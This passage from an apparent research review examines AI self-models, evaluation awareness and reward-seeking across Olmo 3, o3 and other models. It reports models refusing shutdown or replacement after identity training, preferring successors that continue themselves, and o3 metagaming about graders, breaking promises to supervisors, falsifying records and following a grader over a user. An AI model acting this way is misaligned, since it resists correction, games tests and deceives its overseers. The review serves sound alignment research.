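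Hao and Ho deliberately changed self-descriptions by training copies of five chat models on five different definitions of "I", with 1,200 short dialogues for each definition. The dialogues stated what the model is and when it ends. For example, a model that learned to identify with its weights learned that it ends when no copy of those weights exists. They removed any dialogue that expressed a preference, intention or value judgement, or made a claim about experience.

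They then gave the models proposals to permanently end one thing, such as the weights or the running process, while keeping everything else and losing no performance. In other scenarios, the proposal was to shut the model down, delete its weights and hand its work to either an identical deployment elsewhere or an unrelated model.

| What "I" refers to | Change in refusals to end it (percentage points) | Accepts an identical replacement | Accepts an unrelated replacement |
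|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | +45 | 74% | 18% |
| Running process | +52 | 11% | 5% |
| Model family | +27 | 74% | 28% |
| Preferences | +24 | 84% | 13% |
| Goal | +8 | 95% | 52% |

When a proposal concerned something the model did not identify with, refusals fell in 14 of 20 comparisons, so the models did not simply become more protective of everything. For instance, models that identified with their family became 17 to 35 points less likely to refuse the other four kinds of proposal.

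In both versions of the replacement scenario, the maintainer deletes the model's weights. Models that identified with their weights accepted this 74% of the time when the same weights would survive elsewhere and 18% of the time when they would not, so their choices depended on whether the thing they had learned to call "I" would still exist. This counts against explaining the refusals by word association, in which a model that has read a lot about weights might favour any option that keeps weights.

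A simple change to the network may still have produced this pattern. Wang and colleagues found that a fixed steering vector could make a model take risks only when a trigger phrase was present, so conditional behaviour does not prove that the mechanism is complicated.

The dialogues also never stated that ending is bad. The models probably learned that from human writing, in which most characters would rather not die. On this explanation, a model learned from the training what would count as its death, and it already expected characters to avoid dying. This fits the text view well and doesn't require the network to have examined its own weights or goals.

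The training also changed the models' choices about successors. Before it, they chose to make a more capable successor a continuation of themselves, rather than a system that follows its operator, in 4% of responses. After it, models that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so in 43 to 48%. All of these figures come from models choosing among listed options in imaginary situations, and no model copied itself or resisted anything. There was only one training run for each model and definition.

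The Llama Nemotron experiment is still the better evidence for behaviour in the ordinary sense. In that experiment, a model read about its own coding habit and then wrote code that way.

In *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026), James Chua and three colleagues fine-tuned models to claim to be conscious, a description with far more associations. According to Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, the models then said they disliked having their reasoning monitored, were sad about being shut down, wanted lasting memory and autonomy, and deserved moral consideration. None of this was explicit in the training text. The shift was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two open models, and the models remained cooperative on practical tasks.

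Chua's training changed many attitudes at once, whereas each of Hao and Ho's definitions mostly affected one. A likely reason is that claims of consciousness in human writing come with familiar wishes and fears, while few people have written about being a set of weights. If so, how much a new self-description changes other attitudes depends on what usually accompanies it in text, rather than on how well it fits the rest of a self-model.

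Ishikawa and colleagues looked for effects on ordinary tasks. They used RL on 90 questions, such as "Do you fear death?", to train five small models to give more human-like answers, and trained a second set of copies with the reward reversed. The human-like models were better at resisting questions designed to make them agree with the user, but did worse on a test of truthfulness. The comparison shows that the two sets differed, but not which one had changed. The training also rewarded expressions of a will to survive, so it targeted more than self-description.

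The deflationary reading may also apply in this direction. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values* (2026) builds a steering vector from the difference between answers that claim consciousness and answers that deny it. If adding this vector can change both the claim and a model's other stated beliefs, the claim need not be what changes the beliefs. The vector could change both by moving the model towards human-sounding text.

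A model can hold on to a self-description that does not make sense, but one experiment suggests that models prefer coherent ones. In *The Artificial Self* (2026), Raymond Douglas and colleagues gave models an identity in the system prompt and asked them to rate how much they would like to switch to others. The models strongly disliked one option, a self-contradictory identity that defined the model as its weights.

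A follow-up with five models used contradictory versions of several identities. The models still rated every coherent identity above its contradictory counterpart. But when they started with a contradictory identity, it received the highest average rating in 36 of 48 comparisons. Most of this effect came from GPT-4o and Grok 4.3, which seemed to treat whatever was in the prompt as the standard. Claude Opus 4.6 usually identified the contradictions but sometimes attributed them to real uncertainty about what it is.

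The ratings may partly reflect a reluctance to change instructions, since a model can "switch" to its present identity without changing anything. Still, a system that checked descriptions against a detailed model of itself should have more readily rejected one that could not be true.

### One self-model or many separate records

Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that models have a separate form of self-awareness for each kind of behaviour. They found that the steering vectors for risky choices and insecure code were almost unrelated, with cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. When they removed the part of the risk vector that overlapped with the code vector, self-description about risk barely changed. Steering one task with the other's vector gave correct self-descriptions in only 10 to 22% of answers.

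Low similarity between steering vectors is weaker evidence against a single self-model than it seems. Wang and colleagues retrained steering vectors for a single task from different random starting points and got vectors that were also quite dissimilar, so low similarity does not show that two vectors do different things. More importantly, a single self-model would still need different contents for different facts, and what it represents about the model's gambling would not reveal anything about its programming. To find out whether there is a single self-model, researchers would have to look at how the model reads these contents rather than whether they differ.

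The introspection adapter is the best evidence that models have a shared way of putting their habits into words, since one small addition worked for many unrelated habits. The evidence against a unified self-model is that models reported separate habits without naming the aim behind them, learned rules they could not list, and kept self-contradictory identities. These findings fit better with many separate records, which the model can sometimes put into words in a shared way, than with a single self-model.

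A decisive experiment would train one model to take risks and write insecure code, using data in which a named character avoids risks and writes secure code. If fine-tuning only pushes the model towards the concept of risk, it should describe itself and the character in the same way. If it describes them differently, researchers could try to find and disable the parts of the network that its reports about its own risk-taking depend on. If the model stores each fact about itself separately, only those reports should fail. If it has a single self-model, its reports about its own code should fail too, but its reports about the character should not. If its reports about the character also fail, the model has a general ability to describe agents and treats itself as one of them.

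Researchers could then use the same model to test whether behaviour follows self-description. They would edit the parts they had found until the model described itself as cautious, without giving it new examples of choices. If it kept making risky choices, its self-description would be only a report, with no influence on what it chose. If it began making safer choices, and its answers about other people's attitudes to risk stayed the same, it would be using information about itself to decide what to do.

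## What post-training adds to a base model

Most of the experiments on habits and self-descriptions started from a finished chatbot, so they can't show how much the model already represented about itself before it was trained to be an assistant. The text view predicts that most of this information comes from pretraining, when the model is trained on text about AI, while the objective view predicts that almost none does, because recognising itself doesn't help a network whose predictions never affect its input.

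Olmo 3 is the best model for studying what post-training adds, because versions from every stage of its training are public. Three studies have tracked different abilities across these stages, and a fourth has counted how often the model's written reasoning mentions that it might be facing a test.

| What the researchers measured | Where it first appears | Effect of other stages |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a probe can tell tests from ordinary use | Base model | SFT strengthens it, then little changes |
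| Whether the model is more confident on its own text | SFT, in the assistant role only | DPO extends it to other roles, RL widens it |
| Whether the model detects an injected concept | DPO | SFT alone does not produce it |
| How often its reasoning mentions a possible test | SFT (rare before) | DPO lowers it, RL raises it |

These results conflict only if a model has a single self-representation that is either present or absent.

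### Confidence on one's own text

G. and Lindsey found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) while writing its own replies and 1.74 nats while reading ordinary web pages. This gap proves little, because chatbots write more predictably than the web does. They therefore had five chat models answer the same 20 questions, then had each model read all the answers. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If Llama's prose were just the easiest to predict, all five should have had their lowest entropy on Llama's answers.

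The effect grew with model size, from close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion, though there were only two or three models in each size class. A drop of 0.1 nats cuts the effective number of possible next words by about 10%, and 0.4 nats by about a third.

The base model of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 did not have lower entropy on its own text than on other models' text. After SFT it did, but only when the text appeared as the assistant's message. When the same text appeared as a user's message or with no chat template, the model had higher entropy on its own text than on other models' text. After DPO, it had lower entropy on its own text in all three formats, and RL widened the gap modestly.

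The base model's result is the least certain of these. Each version of Olmo read its own writing, and a base model's writing is probably more erratic than the polished chatbot answers used for comparison, which could hide a small advantage. In a similar test with Llama, the base model read the chat version's replies rather than its own text. A fairer test would compare how a base model reads its own text with how it reads text from other base models.

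### How surprise affects confidence

G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to a mechanism that keeps track of surprise. When a word arrives to which the model had given probability P, its surprise is S = −log P. The model's entropy H just before the word arrives is the surprise it should expect on average if the word comes from its own predictions. G. and Lindsey added single words of varying surprise to a fixed text and measured the new entropy H′. The results roughly fitted a straight line:

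(H′ − H)/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + b

In an invented example with H = 2, a = 0.3 and b = 0, a word with a surprise of 3 raises the entropy by 15%, to 2.3, and a word with a surprise of 1 lowers it to 1.7. If b is −0.2 instead, even a word exactly as surprising as expected lowers the entropy to 1.6.

The slope a was similar in the base and chat models. The constant b was close to zero in the base model. In the chat model, it was close to zero on web text but strongly negative in the chat format. When G. and Lindsey steered the network's representation of surprise, the entropy of its output changed by about the amount expected from the steering, so this representation affects the output.

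The base model therefore already has the surprise mechanism. Becoming less confident after a surprising word helps a network predict other people's writing, because an odd passage usually stays odd. Post-training adds a downward drift in entropy in the chat format. Few words are unexpected in text the model wrote itself, so the entropy falls, which makes the next words it writes even less surprising. This loop doesn't require the model to represent who the author is.

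One control suggests that the network registers more than surprise. G. and Lindsey kept the chat format but replaced the assistant's messages with ones from a much smaller model. The directions that represented entropy and surprise in those messages were nearly unrelated to the ones the network used for its own. But the smaller model's messages probably differed in quality as well as authorship, and either difference could have produced the change.

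### Recognising one's own text when asked

Surprise alone can't explain how a model answers when asked whether it wrote a text. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct one-sentence news summaries and asked whether it had written them. It claimed its own summaries with a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 and almost never claimed human ones. It also almost never claimed famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence, although these are among the least surprising texts it can read.

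The model was recognising a style more than an author, since it was about as likely to claim its base model's summaries as its own. G. also had the model write summaries as 22 characters. Answering as the ordinary assistant, it then claimed the librarian's summaries with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with a probability of 0.05, although the same network had written both. The more the assistant's entropy on a summary exceeded the character's own, the less likely the model was to claim it (r = −0.81). The network evidently treats the assistant character as "me".

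Other studies have had less success. *Know Thyself?* (2025) had ten models judge texts from all ten. Blandfort and Pawar describe the result as consistent failure, with performance rarely above chance. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* mentions a study in which models picked the answer they thought best, regardless of who wrote it.

However, a network that answers wrongly may still have the information. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) trained classifiers on models' internal activity. These classifiers could distinguish a model's own news summaries from human ones even without the prompt that had produced the model's summaries, while a method that used only the model's average surprise could not.

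*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) directly studied the gap between the information inside a model and the answers it gives, using the simpler question of whether a human or an AI wrote a text. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 labelled at most 7% and 14% of their own chat messages as AI-written, though many of these messages imitated particular students' styles. In six open models, linear probes separated human from AI texts well, but the models' answers often ranked human texts as more likely to be AI-written than the AI texts.

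Post-training made this worse on average, lowering d′ by 0.34. Here d′ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the two groups of texts as ranked by the model's answers. On another task, judging statements that contain a "not", probes could distinguish true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models still answered badly. Post-training fixed their answers. So post-training can make a model's answers reflect what it represents more or less accurately.

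### Noticing words that somebody else inserted

A developer can prefill a reply by writing its first words before the model continues. G. and Lindsey told Llama that its reply might have been prefilled and asked it to judge afterwards whether it had been. In one case, the question was "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and the prefill was "Haggis is". In the five subject areas where short prefills reliably triggered detection, Llama reported a prefill with a probability of 0.56 to 0.99.

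The researchers then replaced what the network had stored about the question with what it would have stored for a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 in four of the areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. The replacement lowered the probability even when it was made after the reply was complete, just as the model began to assess it. The surprise mechanism acts word by word during the reply, so this timing suggests a different mechanism.

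A further test supports this. G. and Lindsey split the effect of the replacement into the part along the representations of entropy and surprise and the remainder. The part along those representations didn't change the verdict, and the remainder reproduced the full effect. A model can therefore become less confident on unfamiliar words without using the same information to report that the words aren't its own.

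G. and Lindsey interpret the second route as a comparison between the reply and a stored intention. But the replacement also changed which question the network had stored. A reader would see nothing odd in a request to describe haggis followed by "Haggis is", whatever they believed about the writer's intentions. Lindsey's earlier experiment is better evidence that a model can consult an intention, because injecting "bread" made Claude accept the word as intended without changing the question.

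### Detecting an injected concept

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that base models fail at detecting injections because they say yes indiscriminately. The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in 42.3% of trials without one, and about as often in trials with one. Olmo's base and SFT versions also produced many false alarms. After DPO, Olmo produced almost none and still detected some injections.

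DPO differs from SFT in more than its data. Its loss for a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂ is

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))])

where π is the probability the model now gives an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, β sets the strength of the preference and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. This loss depends on the difference between the two answers, whereas the SFT loss falls whenever the example answer becomes more probable.

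The researchers tested which part of DPO matters by briefly training Olmo's SFT version further on 5,000 pairs of answers. The scores below are the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, so a model that always answers "no" scores zero.

| Extra training | Score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| A different loss that also contrasts the two answers | +14.3 |
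| DPO without π₀ | +12.8 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected answers shuffled | +0.6 |
| SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

The contrast between better and worse answers clearly matters. DPO worked even when applied directly to the base model (+8.4), so SFT is not a necessary first step. But the shuffled pairs contained no consistent preference and still moved the score about 12 points, almost half the improvement from standard DPO. Training on them may simply have made the model less likely to say yes. That can raise a negative score to zero, but a clearly positive score requires the model to distinguish the two kinds of trial.

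The subject of the pairs hardly mattered. Pairs from a multilingual set alone gave +14.9, and pairs about mathematics alone gave +7.8. This is a problem for the text view, because the model did not need to read about introspection to improve at it. It is equally a problem for a simple incentive argument, since no stage of training rewarded the model for noticing injected vectors. The researchers don't know why contrast helps. It may cancel whatever the two answers have in common, including a habit of agreeing with the question, so that training acts on what distinguishes them.

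The effect is also small and fragile. After standard DPO, Olmo both detected and named the concept in only 7% of injection trials. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the score to −0.3, meaning the model no longer distinguished trials with an injection from those without. The best attempt to reproduce the ability in Gemma's base model scored +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's finished model, so Google's recipe involves much more than DPO on 5,000 pairs.

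Post-trained Gemma detects injections through a circuit with two kinds of features. Later features, called gates, produce the default "no" and are most active when nothing has been injected. A very large number of earlier features, called evidence carriers, suppress the gates, and each responds to disturbances in a particular direction. When the researchers returned up to 200 of the strongest gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' suppressed activity into trials without an injection, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time.

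The main gate responds much more weakly to injections in Gemma's base model than in the post-trained model. Post-training therefore seems to build a circuit that answers "no" by default and that a disturbance can switch off, though nobody has shown that DPO builds the same circuit in Olmo.

Even so, "absent in base models" is too strong as a general claim about detecting injections. In Rubin and colleagues' experiment, the finished base version of Olmo 3 could usually say which sentence they had altered. Their question told the model that a sentence had been altered, so it didn't need a sensible default answer. The base model apparently has usable information about an injection, at least when it comes in the first layer, but it lacks a reliable way to decide whether to report one.

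Post-training can also hide the ability it helps to create. In Gemma, removing the refusal direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and the rate at which the model both detected and named the concept from 4.6% to 24.1%. The same change had a much smaller effect on Olmo, where the largest gain was 14.6 points and the average gain at the same injection strength was negligible.

In a second method, the researchers trained models, without removing anything, on about 1,000 pairs in which the preferred answer affirmed having some kind of internal state and the rejected answer denied it. This generally improved detection of injections and kept false alarms near zero. Supervised fine-tuning on the same material did not have this effect and often made the models claim injections whether or not there were any.

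### Telling a test from ordinary use

Information about the model's situation appears earliest. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* built a probe from prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", then applied it to questions from an honesty benchmark and to real chat requests. The probe could already separate the benchmark questions from the chat requests in Olmo's base models. SFT improved the separation, and later stages changed it little.

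The probe's direction changed at the same point. Its cosine similarity between the base and later versions was 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the larger one. Between any two versions after SFT, it was at least 0.998. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) found a similar pattern in other internal structures. SFT moved them further from the base model than RL did, and RL after SFT left them mostly unchanged.

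SFT may make many kinds of information easier to read from a chat prompt, rather than specifically teaching a model about tests. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used probes on the older Olmo 2 to read quite different information, which the prompt itself had supplied. The probes' accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at SFT and then levelled off.

A base model can also distinguish exam questions from casual requests without representing that it is the one taking the exam. Different text follows each, so telling them apart helps the model predict what comes next. The benchmark questions also differed from the chat requests in topic and style, and Devbunova's work shows that a probe can easily pick up such differences.

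The probe's scores barely predict when the model mentions being tested, though they should help predict this if the probe tracks the model's view of its own situation. Across six models and all their layers, the rank correlation between the probe's score on a prompt and another model's rating of the reply stayed below 0.19, and in four of the models it was no better than for random directions.

The correlations are low partly because only 6.1% of the larger Olmo's replies scored above zero. With so many ties, even a probe that ranked all of those replies above all the others would reach a correlation of only about 0.41, though the observed values are still well below that. Adding the probe's direction to the network made models mention tests more, but the effect grew from stage to stage only in the smaller Olmo. In the larger one, it was strongest in the base model.

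A model's remarks about being tested come more clearly from post-training. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) gave 444 harmful or suspicious requests to versions of the 32-billion-parameter model from different stages of training and looked for such remarks in its reasoning. At the final pretraining checkpoint, about 1.2% of the chains of reasoning contained one. The rate was much higher during SFT, dropped sharply after DPO and rose again during RL.

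The SFT and DPO data sets shared 6,735 safety prompts. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the SFT answers to these prompts, and in 21% of them it considered the possibility that it was being tested. In this case, the text view can explain simply what SFT does, because the trained model copied DeepSeek-R1's habit.

The fall during DPO is harder to explain. A possible test was mentioned in 8% of the preferred answers, which came from Qwen3-32B, and in 1.6% of the rejected ones, which came from a much smaller Qwen. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the model mentioned tests less because the preferred answers mentioned them less often than the SFT answers did. But DPO trains a model toward whatever distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones, so this difference should have made the model mention tests more. Some other difference between the answers probably outweighed it.

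### What the base model already has

A base model already has three abilities that post-training can build on. It tracks how surprising its input is, distinguishes text that looks like a test from text that doesn't, and can locate a disturbance when it has information that there is one. The first two help it predict other people's writing. The evidence does not show that a base model uses any of the three as a source of information about itself.

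Post-training connects these ingredients to the assistant by linking low entropy to the assistant's role and giving the model a default answer that an internal disturbance can override. This fits the text view in that pretraining supplies most of the ingredients, though text about AI explains only some of them. It also fits the objective view in one respect, since a model can carry information long before training gives that information a use.

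Ettinger and colleagues added assistant-like text near the end of the Olmo base models' training, so even these models are not examples of plain pretraining. Each later stage changes both the data and the loss, so we can't tell which change produced an ability just from the stage at which it appears.

### Why other models' answers are enough

Surprisingly, Olmo became more confident on its own text after training on answers that other models had written. In the data sets that Bharadwaj and Kirk examined, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the SFT answers and two Qwen models wrote the DPO pairs. If none of the training text is the network's own, recognizing its own text cannot lower its loss. So by the simple incentive argument, the advantage should first appear at RL, two stages later than it does.

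G. and Lindsey suggest that the effect could build on itself. SFT makes the model more confident in the assistant's role, whoever wrote the examples. The text it then generates is less surprising, so the surprise mechanism it already had lowers its entropy further. The model's own text benefits most because it best matches the model's predictions. This explains why the advantage begins in the assistant's role. It less easily explains why DPO extends the advantage to other roles, though G. and Lindsey suspect that rewarding preferred answers rather than accurate predictions contributes.

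On this explanation, the model's greater confidence on its own text is a side effect of post-training, and the incentive argument does not cover side effects. The argument could still be right, but the entropy result would no longer be evidence that training has taught the model to recognise itself. The only remaining support in these experiments is that the gap widens further during RL, which could also happen because RL makes the model more confident in general.

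The mark that Li and colleagues found on a model's own messages may be a better candidate for something RL teaches. They tested whether models use it when nobody asks about authorship. In a guessing game, the model saw a message whose writer claimed to have chosen a secret number, and it had to work out whether to guess the number or wait for a guess. Where the game worked well enough to test, editing the mark either shifted the model's choice of role in the expected direction or had no effect.

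Qwen3.8-27B has this mark, while Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B, which share its architecture, do not. Li and colleagues conjecture that the mark forms when a model learns by RL to act as an agent, because it then has to distinguish its own records from tool results and other people's messages. On the objective view, self-recognition should be useful with exactly this mixture of sources. But Alibaba may have changed many other things between these versions. Recognition also depends on formatting. When Li and colleagues left out an empty reasoning block that the template normally adds to Qwen3.8's earlier messages, the probability that the model recognised them as its own without reasoning first fell from 0.79 to 0.10.

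The most useful training run would separate the effect of learning from one's own text from the other effects of RL. Researchers would start with two base models of at least 30 billion parameters, trained from different random starting points on data without chatbot conversations or worked reasoning. One model, the writer, would learn by ordinary RL from its own scored answers. The other, the reader, would learn only from the writer's answers and scores, using the same loss with a correction for the difference in how likely each model was to produce those answers.

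Olmo 3 includes a partial version of this experiment, since Ettinger and colleagues trained some 7-billion-parameter models by RL directly from the base model. Those models could show whether the entropy advantage requires SFT or DPO, but they have no matching readers, and the advantage may be too small to measure reliably at that size.

During the run, researchers would compare each model's entropy on its own text with its entropy on text from the other and from a third model. The writer and the reader should develop the advantage about equally if it is a side effect of growing confidence, but it should be much larger in the writer if it depends on learning from one's own actions. Detecting injected concepts should follow a different pattern. RL raises the probability of better answers relative to worse ones, so if that ability depends on this contrast, both models should acquire it, even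 though the reader never learned from its own text.

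## Whether reinforcement learning makes models reason about how they are graded

Olmo 3 mentioned possible tests more often during RL, but it may first have picked up the habit by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The objective view makes the stronger prediction that reward alone should push a model to represent its training situation, even if nobody trains it to do so. RL favours whatever raises a model's score, and a model can often score higher by working out how it is scored.

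The most detailed evidence comes from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) looked for changes in the reasoning that o3 writes before it answers. They studied a period when OpenAI was using RL to improve the model's capabilities, before any safety training.

### What rose during o3's training

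In tabletop games, a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the story to decide what a character does. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the word to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. A model that follows an instruction only because a monitor might catch it breaking the rules is metagaming, whether in training, in a test or in ordinary use.

Metagaming is broader than evaluation awareness. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in a test, and it can be wrong about what the grader rewards. For example, it may realise that a task tests its alignment but conclude that the grader wants it to obey every instruction, when the right response is to refuse a dangerous one.

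At the start of this stretch, 2% of the model's responses to alignment tests mentioned that it might be in such a test. By the end, 20.6% did, although the training included no alignment tests. The rate stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model had not learned to mention this everywhere. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test, according to an automated monitor that read the model's reasoning. OpenAI has seen similar increases in more recent RL runs.

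In one task, which pressures the model to falsify records, metagaming rose steadily while reasoning length stayed roughly constant. So longer reasoning, which gives a model more chances to mention a grader, probably doesn't explain the rise in that task.

Another check varied the incentive in the prompt. Both versions stated that the model was being evaluated, but in the first, scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment, and in the second, scoring below the threshold would. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly over training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly on purpose. In the second, it could just answer as well as possible.

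A footnote on OpenAI's research blog reports that, when researchers asked the model afterwards whether a conversation was real or a test, its ability to tell did not improve significantly over the same stretch. This may be the most important finding for the origin of self-models. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that RL changed how readily the model brings up the subject rather than what it can recognise. This fits the evidence from Olmo, whose base models already carried information that separates tests from ordinary requests.

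The text view can explain why the model had the idea of a test in the first place, and reward can explain why that idea became more common. However, neither the length check nor the incentive check shows that metagaming earned o3 more reward. RL can also change a model's habits as a side effect, as it may have done with Olmo's confidence in its own writing.

### Self-knowledge or confused problem-solving

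A sceptic could read the same reasoning as that of a confused problem-solver. A programmer whose code has to pass hidden tests will also wonder what they check, and we wouldn't call that a model of the self.

The model's choice of words supports this reading. In one passage, it used "the evaluation" and "the training environment" for what seemed to be the same thing. It also mentioned "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, but the model used the name loosely for things connected with deception, testing or alignment. The model also answered incorrectly when asked whether the question itself was part of its developers' oversight process.

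Schoen and Nitishinskaya accept that the reasoning is confused. They found it so hard to interpret that they could not always tell whether the model believed it was in training or in an alignment test. They reply that metagaming doesn't require a correct belief, or even a settled one. A model that guesses wrongly about who is scoring its work may still act on the guess.

They also have evidence that the reasoning is more than noise. Early in the run, the model rarely used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and more often to refer to something outside the story of the task. It also searched its working environment for a grader more often. In an online discussion, Schoen adds that models don't always have a single grader in mind, but in many environments they do look for a literal one. They also seem to reason about which graders usually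 go with which kinds of task.

Another experiment suggests that "evaluation awareness" is the wrong name for this. Researchers steered the model along a direction that was supposed to separate tests from deployment. The results were inconsistent, and in some cases steering either way removed the misaligned actions. Schoen and Nitishinskaya infer that the distinction between tests and deployment is not the one that matters for this model's behavior. But steering may also have disturbed the network in ways unrelated to either concept.

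I don't expect better transcripts to settle this, because the two readings are compatible. The model does seem to represent a process that scores its work, which is enough to rebut the claim that its words refer to nothing. But the sceptic is right that a model has little information about its own circumstances if it can't identify whether it is in training.

### What later training changed

Before release, o3 went through further training, including safety training. Its effect on metagaming differed greatly between tasks:

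| Task | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problem with no solution | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Questions where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Pressure to falsify records | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

The last row looks like a success, since the model stopped falsifying records and almost stopped discussing how the task would score it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to leave its thoughts about the grader out of its written reasoning. A third possibility is that safety training made the right answer so obvious that the model no longer had to deliberate. It might then still recognise the test but have no reason to mention it.

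What a model writes is therefore an uncertain guide to what it represents. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites two findings from Anthropic about models' internal representations. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, linear probes could distinguish environments that were easier to exploit for reward from those that were harder to exploit, and this distinction grew over training.

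As well as probing Fable 5, Anthropic steered it against its representation of the grader, which changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This suggests that the representation helped the model score well. The o3 study lacks this kind of evidence. Ruling out general damage to the network would require a control with an equally strong push in an unrelated direction.

Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model knew it was in deployment.

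### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If we can't rely on what a model writes about its grader, we can change its beliefs about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this to measure reward-seeking. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour.

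Reward-seeking and metagaming can occur separately. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, points out that a model may reason about oversight and then ignore what the grader rewards. A model may also meet the criteria of a grader that the task openly describes, without considering anything outside the task.

Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents, such as papers, memos and news articles, that described what graders reward. They didn't state the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might take the statement for a test. Berglund and colleagues had used descriptions of chatbots in a similar way, but Højmark's documents didn't describe how any model behaves, so the model could not simply imitate them.

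Their first attempts failed. When models read that one authority preferred a certain coding style, they tended to assume that other authorities preferred it too. A model that switched style could then have been trying to please its users. The solution was to put two authorities in conflict:

1. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards, say, double quotation marks in code, while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones.
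2. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks, which did not mention the preferences, and recorded how often each used double quotation marks.

If R₁ and R₂ are the rates for the first and second copies, the measure of how far the model sides with the grader is

Δ = log(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − log(R₂/(1 − R₂))

This is a difference in log-odds, positive if the model sides with the grader and negative if it sides with the leadership. Højmark and colleagues preferred it to R₁ − R₂ because a habit that is almost universal or absent has little room to change in percentage points.

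They applied the method to four versions of o3 from the same stretch of RL, using three coding style choices and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. This required 36 fine-tuned copies of each version. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more and more as RL went on. When two of the other authorities conflicted, the model's preference between them changed little.

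That contrast is the best part of the design because, if a later version were just better at absorbing documents of any kind, its response to conflicts between users and leadership should have grown too. The results were less consistent across individual sets of tasks. The increase was clear in two of the four sets that the team had also used to validate the method, but smaller and mixed in the other two.

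Quotation marks have no moral importance, so the team also tested the model on a conflict between honesty and finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish the task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Δ |
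|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the first set hardly changed that rate, but the second set made it keep its promise in most cases. The pattern was similar in a task that put pressure on the model to falsify records. This helps explain how good behaviour in a test could depend on what the model believes the test rewards.

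Højmark and colleagues checked the method on copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, users or the leadership. The method usually identified which of these a copy had been trained to please, but the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. On one coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

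This is stronger evidence than o3's written reasoning because it shows that beliefs about the grader affect what the model does, but it still doesn't show that the model represents itself.

### Knowing the grader and knowing oneself

A grader is part of a model's environment, just as the floor is part of the environment of Lipson's robots. If a grader gives higher scores to code with double quotation marks, a model can use that fact without representing anything about itself.

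One of Højmark and colleagues' examples shows how little self-knowledge a model may need to reason about how it is graded. A user asked the late version of o3 for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewards even numbers. The model replied "4". It had to notice the grader and put the grader's criterion ahead of the user's request, but all the information it needed was in the prompt.

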